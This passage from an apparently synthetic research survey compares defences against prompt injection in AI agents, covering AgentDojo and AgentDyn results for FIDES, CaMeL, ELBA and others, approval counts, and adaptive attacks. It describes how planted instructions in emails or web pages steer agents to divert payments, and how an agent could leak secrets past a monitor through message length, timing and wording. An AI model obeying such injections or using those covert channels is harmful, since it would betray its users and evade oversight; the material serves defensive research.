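- **Length.** The system sends data in blocks of a fixed size and pads the last one. An outsider can still count the blocks, so a message of one to four blocks can carry up to 2 bits.
- **Wording.** In sensitive settings, messages must follow a template or use values from a fixed list, so an agent has fewer ways to hide information in its choice of words.
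- **Timing and rate.** The system groups outgoing requests into fixed time windows and limits how many it sends.

Their paper presents a design without measurements. Metere tested a monitor on several text channels. With the default settings, which make only harmless changes such as removing invisible characters, the monitor closed five channels completely. It detected four others but let all their information through: spacing, punctuation, synonyms and encoded blocks of text. To close those four, the monitor had to rewrite or block messages. Metere designed both the monitor and the attacks, so the channels it closed completely may still leak under an attack designed by someone else.

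*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing error messages with a result in a standard format and making the success and error branches take the same steps and the same time. The format alone is not enough, because Larkin can still tell which occurred if the agent emails Larkin only after a success. If a missing file and a forbidden file produce the same reply, the agent cannot tell whether to correct the file name or ask for permission.

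*Operationalizing CaMeL* also recommends making each sensitive operation take as long as its slowest case. If a balance check normally takes two seconds but occasionally takes a minute, every check would have to take a minute. Operations with no natural maximum, such as asking the owner a question, would need a deadline, and some would miss it.

### From a rate limit to bits per day

Suppose the firm's agent may send at most one message to outsiders in each time slot. The agent can choose among d destinations, z padded lengths and t fixed texts, or it can send nothing. If there are s slots per day and one outsider sees all the destinations, the most that the agent can reveal is

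B = s × log₂(1 + d × z × t) bits per day

With a slot every 15 minutes, three destinations, four lengths and eight texts, there are 1 + 3 × 4 × 8 = 97 possible outcomes per slot:

B = 96 × log₂ 97 ≈ 96 × 6.6 ≈ 634 bits per day

A 128-bit encryption key could leave in 20 slots, or five hours. Stricter limits reduce the rate but make the agent slower and less useful:

| Limit | Outcomes per slot | Bits per day | Average wait for a slot |
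|---|---|---|---|
| Every 15 minutes; 3 destinations, 4 lengths, 8 texts | 97 | 634 | 7.5 minutes |
| Every 15 minutes; 1 destination, 1 length, 8 texts | 9 | 304 | 7.5 minutes |
| Every hour; 1 destination, 1 length, 1 text | 2 | 24 | 30 minutes |
| The same, with a dummy message in every empty slot | 1 | 0 | 30 minutes |

The waits are calculated for messages that become ready at random times and never queue. The bound applies when the system fixes the exact sending time within each slot and the agent has no other way to reach outsiders. A web search or a payment would have to count against the same limit.

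At 24 bits per day, the key would take more than five days to leave. The agent could send only a fixed notice such as "We have received your invoice", so it could not answer a supplier's question. Dummy messages would remove the last bit per slot, but Larkin would receive a meaningless notice every hour, and the firm cannot use dummy payments.

Whether the remaining leakage is tolerable depends on the secret. A limit of 24 bits per day protects a customer database well, since a one-megabyte file holds about 8 million bits and would take more than 900 years to send. But the firm's balance could leak within a day, because about 20 bits are enough to reveal it. Metere accepts that an agent can always reveal a bit by sending a message or staying silent, so the aim is to limit the rate of leakage instead of promising that nothing leaks.

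Rates are also hard to estimate for free text. Metere's monitor gives each destination a budget of bits that refills over time, and it counts each character in a block that looks like encoded data as up to 6 bits. An ordinary 20-character reference number could use 120 bits of the budget. Such overestimates don't endanger secrecy, but they can delay or block legitimate messages.

Limiting destinations works best when the agent needs to contact only a few places. In tests by Lan and colleagues, a list of permitted domains blocked every request to the attacker's server. With a stronger system prompt instead, the attack still succeeded in two-thirds of runs. They warn that an attacker may be able to use a permitted site that is compromised or that redirects visitors elsewhere. A research agent also cannot work from a short list of websites.

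A limit on requests to each site would probably help less with the leak that Liang and colleagues found. The attacker already recovered 0.54 of the concepts from StackExchange questions after one level of narrowing, compared with 0.76 after five. The researchers' own defence is to fetch every linked page, which hides the agent's interests among decoys. This reduced the attacker's precision from 0.87 to 0.29, but recall hardly changed, at 0.91, so the attacker still had nearly all the right concepts, mixed with many wrong ones. Even that list might be useful to someone who already suspected what the user was asking about.

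## What protection costs, and what it adds to a resistant model

Hiding an agent's choices among decoys or delays slows the agent down. The other defences block legitimate tasks, use more computing and interrupt people for approval. Whether a defence is worth its drawbacks depends on how many attacks it stops that the model would not have resisted by itself. Most of the evidence on both the drawbacks and the added protection comes from one benchmark, AgentDojo.

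### What AgentDojo measures

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built simulated accounts for four kinds of work: office software, the messaging service Slack, travel booking and banking. In each test, the agent receives a user's task, such as paying a bill, and tools that read and change the account. The attacker has a goal too, such as sending money elsewhere, and the benchmark plants instructions for it in an email, file or web page that the agent is likely to read. Pairing every user task with every attacker's goal in the same environment gave 629 cases:

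40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629

The terms stand for office, Slack, travel and banking. The first number in each term is how many user tasks it has, and these add up to 97. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the benchmark now has more than 900 cases.

AgentDojo reports the share of tasks the agent completes without an attack, the share it completes under attack, and the share of attacks that achieve their goal. Ordinary code calculates these rates by inspecting the account after each run. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't use a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

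In 2024 tests, models completed fewer than 66% of the tasks, and attacks succeeded against the best agents in fewer than 25% of cases. More capable models were often easier to attack, because weaker ones failed at the attacker's task even when they attempted it.

Costa and colleagues found that AgentDojo sometimes counted an attack as successful after a policy had blocked it. It also credited agents with tasks they had completed by guessing or by doing nothing. The benchmark also has no labels, which is a more basic problem for testing information-flow control. Costa and colleagues added their own, marking a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it. Because these labels match the attacks perfectly, the results measure how well the checks work when the labels are right, but not how often a developer would get them right.

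### The tasks FIDES lost

Costa and colleagues published their results in 2025, using GPT-4o and the standard attack that worked best against it. Policy checks cut the 152 successful attacks on the ordinary planner to none, and FIDES with checks let none through either. The checks also stopped many harmless tasks:

| Tasks completed without an attack | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
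| Ordinary planner, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary planner, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Across all 97 tasks, this means that completion fell from about 82% to 41% with the ordinary planner and to 52% with FIDES.

In many of the lost banking tasks, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for instance to schedule a payment or update the user's details. Reading the file made the context untrusted, so the policy blocked the action the user wanted. Costa and colleagues regard these failures as intended. A better model would not prevent them, because the tasks require the flow the policy forbids.

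Other failures were GPT-4o's mistakes, such as confusing variable names, and a better model helps with those. In the travel suite, many tools may run after the agent has read untrusted text as long as no secret leaks, so the checks don't hinder the ordinary planner. FIDES did worse there because GPT-4o handled the hidden variables poorly. With the reasoning model o1, FIDES's completion rate on travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%.

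The benchmark sometimes counted a task as completed when the agent had done it badly. In one banking task, the agent must change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transactions' subject lines, which an outsider could have written, but showed the amounts and dates. The planner judged a large payment suspicious without reading its subject line and changed the password. The policy allowed the change, and the benchmark counted the task as completed.

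### Newer models, same trade-off

Garby and colleagues ran the banking tasks on newer models in 2026, with three attempts at each task. They compared CaMeL with Randori, their agent written in LLMbda:

| Banking tasks completed without an attack | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, checks off | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| CaMeL, checks on | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Randori, checks on | 75.0% | 64.6% |
| Randori, checks on, no endorsements | Not tested | 54.2% |

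There are only 16 different tasks, so the margins of error are at least about 20 percentage points. Randori's completion rate is therefore indistinguishable from CaMeL's with checks off. Turning the checks on roughly halved CaMeL's completion rate with both models.

Part of Randori's lead over the checked version of CaMeL comes from endorsements, which permit some of the tasks that FIDES blocked. Without endorsements, Randori still did better than CaMeL on MiMo-v2.5, but it enforces only a subset of CaMeL's policies, which may explain some of the remaining difference.

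Attacks succeeded in only 2 of Randori's 1,296 attacked runs, both times because it endorsed false payment details. But attacks also rarely worked against CaMeL with its checks off, succeeding in 5 of 622 completed runs. Garby and colleagues explain that in 97 of the 144 pairs of tasks and attacks, the attacker needs an action that the user's task would never include. Planning ahead normally defeats those attacks without any labels. On this suite, CaMeL's checks reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half and stopped attacks that succeeded less than 1% of the time without the checks.

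*Language-Based Agent Control* reports results for the Slack suite on more recent models. The figures are the number of tasks completed out of 21:

| Model | ELBA, policies off | ELBA, policies on | CaMeL, policies off | CaMeL, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 18 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 16 | 9 | 16 | 6 |
| GPT 5.4 | 16 | 10 | 17 | 5 |
| Sonnet 5 | 14 | 8 | 13 | 4 |

With policies on, ELBA completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL, probably because its agents can look at a result before deciding what to do next. The extra model calls made its total running time about three times as long. ELBA still completed six to eight fewer tasks per model with policies on than with them off, so the loss has not disappeared as models have improved.

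### Tasks that change along the way

AgentDojo may understate how much an agent loses by planning ahead. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as requiring the agent to change its plan in response to what it finds. Costa and colleagues classify the tasks by whether the planner has to see the data, which puts the number at about 20.

AgentDyn is a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require replanning. They involve shopping, GitHub and everyday errands, and take about seven steps on average, compared with three and a half in AgentDojo. Each task also includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that asks the agent to log in first. A defence that ignores every instruction in outside content will fail these tasks. With GPT-4o, the results were:

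| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| PIGuard, which filters out suspected injections | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Progent, which updates tool permissions during the run | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT, which can amend its initial plan | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL also completed no tasks with the other three models in the main comparison, probably due more to its fixed plans than to its labels. Li and colleagues did not test FIDES or ELBA, whose planners can react to what they read. They also told the agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation, the usual remedy for a blocked call.

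*ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation. It compares planning a whole task in advance with predicting the likely tools one step ahead. Without attacks, the full plan scored 9.7% to 16.1% on the paper's measure of planning effectiveness, depending on the model, while the one-step predictions scored 58.7% to 72.2%.

### The designs side by side

The next table collects completion rates without attacks for the main designs, including those from earlier sections:

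| Design | Test | Without the protection | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 82% | 52% |
| CaMeL | AgentDojo banking, GPT-5.2 | 67% | 38% |
| CaMeL | AgentDojo Slack, four models | 62–81% | 19–29% |
| CaMeL | AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 53% | 0% |
| Randori | AgentDojo banking, GPT-5.2 | 67% (CaMeL, checks off) | 75% |
| ELBA | AgentDojo Slack, four models | 67–86% | 38–48% |
| PACT | AgentDojo, three models | 46–60% | 38–46% |
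| *SPA* | AgentDojo, one request per task | 53% | 29% |
| PACE | Part of AgentDyn | 67% | 33% |
| AttriGuard | AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58% | 67% |
| AttriGuard | AgentDojo, Llama 3.3 70B | 60% | 54% |

Comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows, because the rows differ in their tasks, models, policies and baselines. The baseline for ELBA, *SPA* and CaMeL on AgentDojo is the same design with its checks turned off, while for most of the others it is an ordinary agent.

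FIDES, CaMeL, ELBA and *SPA* each lost more than a third of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. PACT lost fewer, which fits the evidence that separate rules for each argument block less legitimate work. AttriGuard lost the fewest, but it offers no guarantee and was not tested on the open-ended tasks that are hardest for the other designs.

### Counting approvals

When a call is blocked, the system can ask a person to approve it instead of ending the task. Each request takes up some of that person's attention. Kolluri and colleagues argue that most comparisons overlook this by measuring a protected agent that isn't allowed to ask anyone for help against an unprotected one that, in practice, would ask before every consequential action.

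Kolluri and colleagues measure the cost in two ways. Let v(τ) be the number of tool calls in run τ that need a person's approval. The approval load is the total over all the tasks that the agent completes:

approval load = Σ v(τᵢ), over completed tasks i

The task completion rate at k, written TCR@k, is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with at most k approvals each. Suppose an agent attempts four tasks, fails one, and completes the others with 0, 1 and 4 approvals. Its load is 5. Its TCR@0 is 25%, its TCR@1 is 50%, and its completion rate with unlimited approvals is 75%.

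They tested four agents on AgentDojo. One was Prudentia, their version of FIDES that can ask the user to endorse untrusted text. Its planner also knows the policies and has to justify reading such text. With GPT-5, the averages over five runs were:

| Agent | Approval load, 97 tasks | Completed with no approvals | Completed with unlimited approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, asks before every consequential call | 52.0 | 35.1% | 72.3% |
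| Ordinary with label checks | 40.4 | 43.4% | 72.3% |
| FIDES | 41.3 | 57.1% | 78.9% |
| Prudentia | 7.3 | 72.7% | 80.0% |

Without asking for any approvals, Prudentia completed as many tasks as the ordinary agent did with unlimited approvals. When it could ask, it needed about one approval for every 11 completed tasks, while the ordinary agent needed about three for every four. By this measure, label checks save work, because the system doesn't have to ask for approval when a call complies with the policy.

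Prudentia's advantage depends on the model. With GPT-4o, it needed 23.8 approvals and FIDES needed only 7.8, although FIDES also completed fewer tasks. Prudentia also uses more computing. It read about 22,600 tokens per banking task, compared with about 1,000 for the ordinary agent with label checks, and the estimated cost per task rose from 0.4 to 3.9 cents.

The approval load also omits some of the burden on users. It excludes failed tasks, although agents in most failed runs kept repeating blocked actions, and each repetition could have led to another approval request. It counts every approval equally, but checking a whole email for hidden instructions takes more care than checking one payment. Kolluri and colleagues also assume that people reject every malicious call, which is doubtful if they are asked often. An experiment with real users could test whether seven careful decisions are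 safer than 52 routine ones.

In a second test, on the browser benchmark WASP, injections diverted the ordinary agent in 15–61% of cases, depending on the model and website. None diverted Prudentia, and it needed no approvals. But the only user tasks were posting a comment and upvoting a post, neither of which requires the agent to read anything other users wrote.

### Use in Microsoft's products

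Microsoft gives the cost of approvals as a reason for adopting information-flow control. It says that asking a person to approve every consequential action "scales poorly, erodes vigilance" and takes away the autonomy that makes agents useful. Its implementations are still largely experimental:

- **GitHub Copilot CLI**, a coding agent for the command line, tracks a label for its context if the user turns on an experimental setting. It enforces policies for selected GitHub tools but does not yet cover every tool or other companies' tool servers.
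- **The GitHub tool server** adds labels to its results when the user enables them.
- **Microsoft Agent Framework**, a toolkit for developers, includes a security module that hides untrusted results and provides a quarantined model. Developers can choose whether a violation blocks the call or triggers a request for approval.

In Microsoft's main example, the policy lets an agent work without interruption if it uses only public or only private code repositories. Once the agent has read both an untrusted public issue and private code, the policy blocks it from posting publicly.

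To support another company's tool, a developer has to describe the format of its results, write a function that assigns labels, and write or choose a policy. Microsoft suggests an easier default, which infers labels from the tool's existing description. For example, it would treat everything from a tool that reaches the open internet as untrusted. This is safe but would probably bring back label creep. By building these products, Microsoft has shown that it considers the method practical, but it has not published completion rates or approval counts for them, so it is unclear how much the method hinders everyday use.

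### The case for relying on the model

The strongest argument against label checks is that recent models already resist the attacks in these benchmarks. *Language-Based Agent Control* reports trying all 105 injections in three styles on four models with no policy enforced, and none succeeded in ELBA's 1,260 runs. Enforcing the policies could not improve on that, and the models completed six to eight fewer of the 21 tasks. Pandey and colleagues also found no leak when they audited Claude Sonnet 4.6.

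In the ordinary test, the models' own judgement stopped these attacks. ELBA's structure would not have stopped them, because its sub-agents can read untrusted text and still call tools. The researchers demonstrated this by simulating a successful injection. Whenever a sub-agent received the attacker's text, they removed its real task and left only that text as its prompt. Without policies, 16–42% of the injections succeeded, depending on the model, while none succeeded in 2,940 runs with policies.

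Training a model to resist injections can also balance usefulness and security better than blocking its calls. On AgentDyn, Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama trained this way, completed 55% of the tasks and let 9% of the attacks succeed. Li and colleagues consider it more viable for real use than the other defences they tested. Those rates might be acceptable for a shopping assistant that cannot spend money.

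### Why a perfect score is not a worst case

A fixed list of attacks measures an average, but an attacker only needs the best one. If s(x) is the success rate of an injection x, a benchmark with N injections reports

(1/N) × (s(x₁) + s(x₂) + … + s(x_N))

while a determined attacker looks for the text x that makes s(x) as large as possible. An average of zero over the list says little about texts that are not on it. Models may also recognise the list. Li and colleagues think that many newer models have probably trained on the standard attack templates, and they admit that AgentDyn's own attacks are weak against the latest models. Debenedetti and colleagues warned in 2024 that it is easy to build a defence that stops any specific attack.

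Attacks that adapt to the defence succeed much more often than fixed ones. In *AutoDojo*, the filter PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on an agent using GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the adapted attacks succeeded. Of the five defences that had nearly eliminated the fixed attacks on that agent, only Progent held up against the adapted ones. *AutoDojo* also reports that Nasr and colleagues, using extensive computing and full knowledge of each defence, broke many published defences more than 90% of the time.

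Most of these results are about added defences rather than a recent model's own resistance. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences, which is more direct evidence that a capable model can still be vulnerable. *AutoDojo* also found that attacks succeed far more often when the user lets outside content decide what the agent should do. Label checks block many of these same tasks, so they reduce task completion partly where protection is most needed.

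Even a very low success rate can matter if an attack reaches many agents. Suppose an injection works once in 1,000 runs. If the runs are independent, a test of 1,260 runs has a 28% chance of finding no success at all. But an attacker whose page reaches 1,000 agents has a good chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

That risk may be acceptable for an agent that summarises newsletters, but if an agent can empty a bank account, a rule that always blocks the transfer may be worth having even if it stops the agent from completing several other tasks.

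### The comparison that would settle it

The most useful experiment would run the newest models in an ordinary agent loop, with and without label checks, on tasks like AgentDyn's. An automated attacker should adapt to each version separately and have the same large number of attempts against both. The attacks should include both commands and false reasons to act, such as a forged late-fee notice. Real people should answer the approval requests, some of which should be malicious.

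The results should give the success rate of the best injection, the harm it caused, and the share of tasks completed at each number of approvals. *Language-Based Agent Control* comes close. It tests recent models on the same tasks with and without policies, but does not use adaptive attacks. If the best injection almost never worked on the unprotected agent in tens of thousands of attempts, label checks would be hard to justify for everyday tasks. If it worked even occasionally, they would still be worth having for payments and other irreversible actions.
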